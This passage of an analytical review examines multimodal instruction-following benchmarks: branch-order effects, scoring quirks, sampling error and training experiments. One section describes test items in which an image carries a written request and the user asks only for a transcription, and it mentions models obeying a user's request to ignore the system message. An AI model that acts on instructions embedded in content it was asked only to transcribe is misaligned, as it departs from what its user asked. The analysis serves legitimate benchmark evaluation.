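The effect of adding constraints is clearer within the Single instructions, which contain no branches. Gemini-3-Pro fully satisfied 62.7% of those with one to four constraints, 51.8% with five to eight and 46.9% with nine or more. The success rate of Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, fell from 38.4% to 7.1%. Gemini-3-Pro's rate fell less than it would if each constraint failed independently. Even if every instruction in its first group had four constraints, a 62.7% success rate would imply about 35% at nine constraints. Longer lists may contain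 a larger share of easy constraints.

### The order of the branches

Liu and colleagues also moved the correct branch to different positions among the same conditions. The video and the correct task stayed the same, so this experiment comes close to isolating the choice of branch. The table shows how often the response covered the correct task.

| Model | Correct branch first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
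| Always takes the first branch (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 76.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3% | 43.1% | 39.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 51 items, so the drop for Gemini-3-Flash could be due to chance. The 41-point drop for Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning is too large for that, and perception alone can't explain it, because the model received the same video each time. This model favors the first branch, so a benchmark that usually put the correct branch first would overstate its ability.

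More branches and deeper trees also made the task harder. Gemini-3-Flash covered the correct task 66.7% of the time with two branches and 56.5% with four. In Nested instructions, Gemini-3-Pro's rate fell from 64.6% for trees with 2 to 4 levels to 55.6% for trees with 8 to 14.

### Choosing a route in simulated buildings

*If, Then, Otherwise* (Lee, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduced CondVLN, which has more than 11,500 conditional navigation instructions for simulated indoor environments. One tells the agent to go to a stool in the kitchen if the kitchen contains a coffee table, and otherwise to a light in the bathroom. An agent that follows the wrong branch can end up in the wrong room. A program writes the instructions from a record of the objects in each room, so the correct branch is always known.

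Ordinary success rates measure whether an agent reaches its destination. CondVLN adds branch selection accuracy to measure the choice of branch more directly. If the correct branch has *m* intermediate goals and the agent reaches the first *k* of them in order, its score is *k*/*m*. An agent that reaches the first two of three goals scores 67%, even if it never reaches the destination.

This removes the need to finish the route, but the agent must still reach the intermediate goals, so one that chooses the correct branch and then gets stuck can score zero. To estimate how much having to choose affects performance, the researchers also gave one agent, VLN-Zero, rewritten instructions containing only the correct route. The table shows branch selection accuracy in four sets of environments.

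| Agent | ReplicaCAD | AI2-THOR | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Nav | 39.2% | 31.8% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| VLN-Zero | 20.3% | 31.5% | 6.8% | 14.1% |
| VLN-Zero, given the correct route | 15.3% | 34.5% | 6.3% | 10.1% |

Rewriting the instructions to give VLN-Zero the correct route raised its scores in only one set of environments, and only by three points. Navigation therefore seems to limit its scores more than choosing the route does. The rewritten instructions helped more in some complex cases, such as those with three levels of conditions, where accuracy rose from 13.9% to 22.7%.

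For instructions without intermediate goals, the metric also leaves out unsuccessful runs but counts successful ones as 100%, which raises the averages. On ReplicaCAD, Open-Nav's conditional success rate (33.3%) is higher than its ordinary success rate (29.0%), although the conditional rate has stricter requirements.

A purer measure would count only runs that reach one of the two destinations. If an agent reached the correct destination in 20 of 100 runs, the wrong one in 5 and neither in 75, its success rate would be 20%, but it would have chosen correctly in 80% of the 25 runs that reached either destination. Those runs might be easier than average, so a benchmark should report both figures.

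### Requests written in the image

Instructions can also conflict without an explicit condition that determines which one applies. In VSysBench, when the user tells the model to ignore the system message, the leading proprietary models mostly still follow it, while the stronger open-weight models usually do not.

In some *MM-IFEval-Pro* items, the image contains a written request, such as to summarize a passage, solve an equation or write a poem, but the user asks only for a transcription. These items test whether the model transcribes the request or carries it out.

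A response passes if its normalized edit distance from the text in the image is below 0.1. In one example, the image contains a request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative". The text has about 200 characters and the answer omits nearly all of them, so the distance is about 0.96 and the response fails.

The check is less reliable when a model both copies the text and acts on it, because the result then depends on the length of the extra answer. A perfect copy followed by the word "Negative" would have a distance of about 0.04 and pass, even though the model had also acted on the request. When InternVL3.5-8B received the parcel text mentioned earlier, which asks for details of the delivery, it copied the text and then listed the origin, destination and delivery time. This added roughly 35 characters and gave a distance of about 0.3,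 so the response failed.

A response can also fail because the model misread the image or added a long introduction, rather than because it acted on the text. Developers could estimate how often this happens by having models transcribe similar images whose text contains no request. If models failed more often on the images with requests, that would be good evidence that the requests caused the difference.

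*MM-IFEval-Pro* reports overall scores with and without these items.

| Model | Without | With | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.40% | 76.80% | +3.40 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.60% | 74.50% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.21% | 78.73% | −2.48 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.50% | 64.64% | −5.86 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.40% | 64.70% | −6.70 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5's higher score doesn't mean that competing text helps it follow instructions. The two columns cover different sets of items, so the score rises if the model does better on the transcription items than on the rest. If *w* is the share of transcription items and *h* is the model's score on them, then:

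score with = (1 − *w*) × score without + *w* × *h*

*MM-IFEval-Pro* gives neither the transcription items' share of the test (*w*) nor each model's pass rate on them (*h*). But *h* can't exceed 100%, so for MiniCPM-V 4.5's score to rise by 3.4 points, *w* must be at least 3.4 / 26.6, or about 13% of the 1,279 test items. If *w* were 15%, MiniCPM-V 4.5 would have passed about 96% of the transcription items and InternVL3.5-8B about 31%. If *w* were 25%, the figures would be 87% and 47%. The models therefore differ far more on these items than their overall scores suggest.

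## What the scores and training experiments show about grounding

Since 2025, several groups have published MM-IFEval results with separate scores for its two levels. The compose level mostly tests text-only constraints, while the perception level tests whether a model can get an answer from the image. If both depended on the same ability, models that do well on one level should do well on the other, and training that raises one score should raise both.

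### MM-IFEval scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 scores in the table come from Ding and colleagues, the Qwen3-VL-8B scores from *MM-IFEval-Pro*, and the other 2026 scores from Zeng and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Compose level | Perception level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2025 | 36.8 | 16 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2025 | 42.7 | 40 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2025 | 53.4 | 43 | 50.8 |
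| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 67.5 | 44 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 71.5 | 44 | 64.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2026 | 61.8 | 39 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2026 | 61.3 | 51 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | 62.7 | 55 | 60.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 2026 | 68.8 | 44 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 63.9 | 60 | 63.0 |

Perception-level scores have improved. Among Qwen models of similar size, they rose from 40 to 51 and then to 60. Qwen3.5-9B scores 16 points higher than GPT-4o did in 2025 on the perception level, but lower on the compose level. Such differences are not visible in the overall score. For example, MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B are less than half a point apart overall but 16 points apart on perception.

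Model size seems to matter less for perception than for written constraints. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 10.7 points higher than Qwen2-VL-7B at the compose level but only 3 points higher at the perception level. InternVL2.5-26B scored higher than InternVL2.5-8B at the compose level (53.5 against 49.6) but slightly lower at the perception level (32 against 36).

These 2026 results cover only open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the larger proprietary models, the closest substitute is *MIBench* (2026), which scores vision-centered and text-centered questions separately but doesn't test constraints. On a smaller version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.7% on vision and 87.2% on text, GPT-5.2 scored 64.0% and 80.0%, and GPT-4o scored 57.4% and 72.2%. The newer models do better on both, but the gap is still about 15 points.

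Qwen3-VL-8B has no such gap in *MIBench*, with 63.2% on vision and 60.4% on text. It almost matches GPT-5.2 on vision but is nearly 20 points behind on text. A small gap can therefore reflect weakness with text rather than good use of images. Similarly, in MM-IFEval, Qwen2-VL-7B has a gap of 2.7 points and GPT-4o has one of 27.5, although GPT-4o scores higher on both levels.

### Two levels, two kinds of score

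GPT-4o's scores of 71.5 at the compose level and 44 at the perception level suggest that it follows written constraints much better than it reads images, but the two levels use different scoring. The compose level must give partial credit to responses that satisfy only some of their constraints, because marking each of its 300 questions right or wrong would make every score a multiple of one third, such as 71.3 or 71.7. The perception-level scores are all whole numbers, which is consistent with marking each of its 100 questions right or wrong.

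Without partial credit, the gap might reverse. If GPT-4o satisfied each of five constraints 71.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all five on about 19% of questions (0.715⁵), less than half its perception-level score. The true figure depends on how its failures cluster, which the published scores don't show.

The gap between a model's two scores also depends on how hard the developers made each set of questions. Smaller print on the posters would have widened it, and stricter word limits would have narrowed it. The gap therefore does not measure how well the model grounds its answers. Score changes within one level are more informative, if they are large enough to rule out chance.

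### Sampling error

With 100 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 44 is about ±10 points:

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.097

GPT-4o's score on a very large set of similar questions could thus plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 54. Most of the differences between perception-level scores in the table are too small to show which model is better.

Comparing a model before and after training is somewhat easier because both versions answer the same questions. The comparison depends on how many answers change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong. For example, training might fix three answers and spoil none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. It takes six changes in one direction, with none in the other, to bring that probability below 5%. A gain of three points at the perception level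 is therefore weak evidence at best.

Compose-level scores are more precise. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval with 300 questions would be about ±3.4 points. A 13-point gain is far outside that range.

### When papers disagree

Sampling error can't explain some of the differences between papers. For InternVL3.5-8B, Zeng and colleagues report a compose-level score of 61.8 and a perception-level score of 39, while *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports 51.6 and 34. The perception-level difference is only five questions, but the compose-level difference of 10.2 points is much harder to attribute to chance, because both scores are for the same model on the same 300 questions. Two other papers' scores for an older model, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, also differ by about ten points.

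A different judge model is one possible cause. In the published version of their paper, Ding and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human ones on 162 constraints from 30 questions. The verdicts differed on 15 constraints, an agreement rate of 90.74%. If about 9% of verdicts are open to dispute, a more lenient judge could raise a score by several points, but probably not by ten on its own.

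Results for smaller models suggest that the lower score for InternVL3.5-8B, the 47.1 overall that *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports, is the unusual one. Liquid AI's *LFM2-VL-3B* lists a slightly higher overall MM-IFEval score, 47.3, for the 2B version. Zeng and colleagues report overall scores of 51.0 for the 4B version and 56.1 for the 8B version, so with their figures the scores rise steadily with size.

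InternVL3.5 models also have inconsistent results on IFEval, which uses no images and no judge model. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* reports a score of 35.4 for InternVL3.5-4B, while *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports 72.6 for InternVL3.5-8B. Doubling a model's size is unlikely to double its score. The prompt format or reasoning mode may strongly affect these models. Zeng and colleagues turned explicit reasoning off for all their tests, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to identify the cause.

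Clerical errors also cause confusion. The main results of *MM-IFEval-Pro* list InternVL3.5-8B's average over four benchmarks as 72.64, the same as its IFEval score, but the four printed scores average 66.6. Ding and colleagues' project page, *MM-IFInstruct/DPO Dataset & MM-IFEval Benchmark*, gives training gains of 11.8 points on MM-IFEval and 10.5 on IFEval, while their paper gives 10.2 and 12.3.

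A ten-point difference between papers is as large as most of the gains from training, so a trained model's score is comparable only with a baseline from the same paper. The exact size of the Qwen family's rise from 40 to 60 at the perception level is also uncertain, because the scores come from three papers.

### Instruction following lost in visual training

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model and training the combination on questions about images. This training can damage the language model's ability to follow instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in models they built from Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

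Their test uses nine text classification tasks and no images. The prompt defines which label the model must output, such as "positive" for a favorable movie review. In harder versions, the correct output for a favorable review is "foo" or even "negative", so the model has to follow the prompt instead of giving the usual label. The score is F1, which combines recall, the share of the correct label's words that appear in the response, and precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the label.

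After training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used set of image questions, one model answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive". The sentiment was right, but the model had been told to output only the label. The scoring ignores "the", so one of the six remaining words matches the label, which gives a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29. Models trained on this dataset scored lower than the language models they came from.

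To find the cause, Shiono and colleagues created four training sets of 5,000 samples each. Two contained images and two contained captions instead, and one set in each pair included instructions about the output format. Models trained with format instructions did better, whether they received images or captions. The lack of such instructions in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the presence of images.

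Adding the 5,000 samples with images and format instructions, about 3% of the combined data, to LLaVA-Instruct-150K recovered much of the loss. With Llama 3.1, F1 rose but recall barely changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%. The model had usually included the right label already and mainly learned to leave out the rest. On LLaVA-Bench, a 60-question test of general image understanding, one model lost a point and the other gained 3.6 points.

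The models are small, and matching a label is a narrow test of instruction following. Still, the experiment shows that compliance with written instructions can fall and recover without a clear change in image understanding. This may also help explain why some open models had low compose-level scores in 2025.

### Training on constraint data

Developers have used three methods to train vision-language models to follow constraints. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example responses. Preference training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred response in a pair than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and receives a higher reward for those that satisfy more constraints.

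Ding and colleagues had a large open model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, respond to prompts from MM-IFEngine, and kept about 23,000 responses that satisfied at least 80% of their constraints. They used these responses as the examples for supervised training and as the preferred responses for preference training. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the rejected responses from prompts without the constraints.

Zeng and colleagues later trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same data and compared this with training on about 15,000 samples from VISA. *MM-IFEval-Pro* used reinforcement learning with 13,547 samples of its own. The table shows how each kind of training changed the two MM-IFEval scores.

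| Model | Training | Compose level | Perception level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | MM-IFEngine, supervised | 45.9 → 59.3 | 21 → 19 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | MM-IFEngine, preference | 45.9 → 58.7 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-IFEngine, supervised | 42.7 → 57.0 | 40 → 38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-IFEngine, preference | 42.7 → 55.2 | 40 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MM-IFEngine, supervised | 62.7 → 65.7 | 55 → 46 |
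| Qwen3.5-4B | MM-IFEngine, preference | 62.7 → 65.0 | 55 → 52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VISA, supervised | 62.7 → 67.2 | 55 → 54 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VISA, reinforcement | 62.7 → 66.9 | 55 → 59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MM-IFEval-Pro, reinforcement | 61.3 → 65.0 | 51 → 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MM-IFEval-Pro, reinforcement | 51.6 → 55.9 | 34 → 33 |

The compose-level score rose in all ten cases, by 7.5 points on average. The perception-level score rose in three, fell in six and stayed the same in one, with an average drop of one point. No single perception-level change means much, but more of them should have been positive if better compliance with written constraints also made models better at getting answers from images. The results fit the view that the two levels depend largely on separate abilities. Wang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from MMIFEvol's separate scores for solving the task and following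 the constraint.

The ten cases are not fully independent, because several share a baseline and all use the same 100 perception-level questions. If those questions happened to be unusually resistant to training, that would affect the results of every experiment.

Older models gained much more at the compose level than newer ones. MM-IFEngine's preference data added about 12.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and only 2.3 for Qwen3.5-4B. Newer models have probably already learned much of what such data teaches.

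### The drop from 55 to 46

The largest perception-level change in the table is the nine-point loss after supervised training on MM-IFEngine's data. Chance is a very unlikely explanation if the only change was nine answers getting worse, but it remains plausible if 21 got worse and 12 got better. Zeng and colleagues don't report individual answers, but the score also fell to 46 after supervised training on data from their simplified version of VISA, which generates samples in one pass without repairing failures or keeping a memory of earlier results.

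| Data used for supervised training | Compose level | Perception level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55 |
| One-pass pipeline | 64.9 | 46 |
| With repair of failed samples | 65.6 | 48 |
| With repair and memory | 67.1 | 51 |
| Full VISA | 67.2 | 54 |

The second case also makes it less convincing that Qwen3.5-4B lost accuracy by imitating MM-IFEngine's example responses, which came from an older model. VISA's samples came from Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model of the same generation, yet the one-pass version caused the same loss.

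Constraint data may also change how a model presents its answers. It mostly trains models to write long responses that address several conditions, while a perception-level question may need only a short, exact answer. A model could read the letters on a poster correctly but add an explanation that causes the checker to reject the answer. Reading the nine or more spoiled answers would show whether this happened.

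Training may also reduce visual accuracy somewhat. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the supervised data, its score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 86.7 to 81.8. After preference training, it was 86.8. But LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score didn't fall with either method.

### Is perception the bottleneck?

A model can't answer a question about small print if its image encoder, which turns the image into features for the language model, loses the letters. Training on instructions would then do little to improve perception-level scores, in line with the results of most of the experiments.

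VISA's results show that the image encoder isn't the only limit. Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the language model and the module that connects the two. Qwen3.5-4B's perception-level score was 46 after supervised training on MM-IFEngine's data and 59 after reinforcement learning on VISA's. Both versions had the same encoder, so any part of the 13-point difference that isn't due to chance must come from how the rest of the model used the encoder's features or wrote the answers.

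Other tests suggest that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than visual perception. The model's score on MathVista, which contains math problems with images, rose from 78.8 to 87.9, but its OCRBench score rose only from 84.9 to 85.6. Because explicit reasoning was turned off, the trained model may have learned to work through problems in the response itself. An easy check would be to compare the length of its responses before and after training.

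Zeng and colleagues also found that, before training, Qwen3.5-4B failed 11.6% of the counting constraints in VISA's samples, 10.2% of those on wording and 8.1% of those on format. Counting objects in an image was therefore only slightly harder than using the required words. The samples had already passed VISA's checks, which may have removed the hardest visual constraints, but these failure rates don't suggest that perception is the main obstacle to satisfying ordinary constraints.

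Reinforcement learning with VISA's data raised the perception-level score by four points, while training with MM-IFEval-Pro's data changed it by one point up or down. VISA's data may have helped because it contains many constraints that depend on the image. Of its 310 constraint types, 181 concern visual attributes or spatial relations, whereas most of MM-IFEval-Pro's rules concern the text. The comparison is suggestive, but the models were different and the gap amounts to only a few questions.

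### Gains on the home benchmark

Training often helps most on the benchmark built with the same pipeline as the training data. The table compares gains on each dataset's own benchmark with gains on other benchmarks. The gains come from preference training for the first two datasets and reinforcement learning for the third.

| Training data | Model | Own benchmark | MM-IFEval | Text-only IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
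| MM-IFEngine | Qwen2-VL-7B | +10.2 | same benchmark | +12.3 |
| VC-IFEngine | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +8.8 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| MM-IFEval-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | +10.6 | +3.1 | +2.8 |
| MM-IFEval-Pro | InternVL3.5-8B | +22.9 | +3.0 | +6.3 |

MM-IFEngine's data raised the IFEval score even more than the MM-IFEval score. IFEval contains no images, so the model must have learned something general about written constraints. The other two datasets helped much less outside their own benchmarks. This may be partly because their models had less room to improve, since Qwen3-VL-8B started at 83.9 on IFEval and Qwen2-VL-7B at 47.4.

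MM-IFEval-Pro's training also rewards the model using the same kinds of rule checks as the benchmark. A model can learn exactly what these checks accept, such as copying the text in an image without adding an introduction. This is useful, but the 22.9-point gain on the matching test overstates how much the model has improved at following instructions in general.

Training had little effect on visual ability. *MM-IFEval-Pro* also tested the trained models on nine general image benchmarks, where the average rose by 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and fell by 0.2 for InternVL3.5-8B. The paper describes InternVL3.5-8B as gaining on science and document tasks, but it reports losses on four of the five science and mathematics tests and on both document tests. Even the gains for Qwen3-VL-8B may not reflect better visual ability, because the paper partly attributes them to answers that are easier for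 a program to extract.

### What VC-IFEval's gains consist of

VC-IFEval's constraints concern the image, so it should be a better test of grounding than MM-IFEval's compose level. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* reports scores of 50.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, 57.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 67.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Preference training on data from the same pipeline raised the Qwen 7B model's score to 66.1, close to the score of the 32B model, which had written the preferred responses.

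These hybrid scores average constraint compliance and image influence, so the gain of 8.8 points means the two parts rose by 17.6 points in total. Either part could account for the whole rise. The abstract of the version in the Findings of ACL 2026 mentions gains in "visual instruction-following accuracy and adherence" but includes no figures, and the preprint's result tables contain only the hybrid score.

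Training on MM-IFEngine's data offers a useful comparison, because that data consists mostly of text-only constraints.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VC-IFEval score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | – |
| MM-IFEngine, supervised | 60.1 | 2.8 |
| MM-IFEngine, preference | 61.2 | 3.9 |
| VC-IFEngine, supervised | 63.0 | 5.7 |
| VC-IFEngine, preference | 66.1 | 8.8 |

Training on MM-IFEngine's preference data raised VC-IFEval scores by 3.9 points, compared with 8.8 for VC-IFEngine's, so a model can apparently improve on VC-IFEval without much practice on visual constraints. The other 4.9 points could come from better use of images, or from learning the style of response that VC-IFEval rewards, which covers each visual constraint in turn and includes many specific details. The judge that compares responses with and without the image can't check whether those details are true.

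Tests with known answers provide little evidence that training improved visual accuracy. After preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 88.3 to 88.5 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, and from 67.2 to 68.3 on MM-Vet. Its scores on two broader benchmarks each fell by 0.4 points. Supervised training lowered three of the four scores.

These results don't rule out a real improvement on visual constraints. A model that used to ignore a request to count the chairs may now give a number, and that number will sometimes be right even if the model counts no better than before. Compliance with the constraint then rises, and the user gets a more useful answer.

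### Removing constraints or images from the training pairs

Both research groups also varied how they produced the rejected responses, either by removing some or all of the constraints from the prompt or by removing the image and keeping the constraints. The first two columns of scores are for MM-IFEval, from Ding and colleagues, and the third is for VC-IFEval, from *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*.

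| How the rejected responses were produced | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 39.7 | 57.3 |
| A third of the constraints removed | 51.5 | 50.4 | 64.4 |
| Two thirds removed | 51.2 | 48.7 | 67.3 |
| All constraints removed | 52.2 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| Image removed | 48.4 | 44.7 | 59.3 |
| Image edited for half, removed for half | – | – | 60.6 |

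Training on pairs in which the rejected response came from a prompt without constraints raised the VC-IFEval score by 11.5 points, while pairs that contrast responses with and without the image raised it by only 2.0. The image pairs should have helped more if models fail mainly because they neglect the image. The results suggest that many failures are omissions, in which the model describes the scene but leaves out the requested comparison or count, and that training against such omissions corrects them.

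The result could also mean that the no-image pairs are poor training material. If the rejected response only points out that no image is present, the model can learn to avoid such replies without learning to look more carefully at images. If the rejected response is a good guess, it may be too similar to the preferred one for the model to learn much from the pair. In some pairs, the rejected response may even be the better one. When two annotators examined 200 pairs from VC-IFEngine's standard preference set, both favored the response labeled as preferred in only 80% of them.

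In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the two responses in a no-image pair also came from different models. The large InternVL model wrote the preferred response with the image, and Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the rejected one without it. Training on these pairs raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on text-only IFEval from 47.4 to 54.7 and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's from 50.7 to 64.8. The models must have learned from differences besides the presence of the image, such as how well each response followed the written constraints.

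*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* concludes from the last two rows that editing images works better than removing them. The 1.3-point difference on 300 items is too small to support that conclusion, and half the samples in the edited condition also had no image. The standard training set, which combines pairs with half the constraints removed and a smaller number with edited images, gave a score of 66.1. That is between the scores for removing a third and two thirds of the constraints, so the edited images made no obvious difference.

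A cleaner experiment would have one model answer the same full prompt twice, once with the correct image and once with a similar image that changes the answer. People would keep only the pairs in which the first response is right about the original image and the second is wrong about it. The two responses could then be closely matched in length, format and coverage of the constraints, and differ mainly in their visual facts. If training on these pairs raised accuracy on new images but left IFEval scores unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence of better grounding than any of the gains reported so far.
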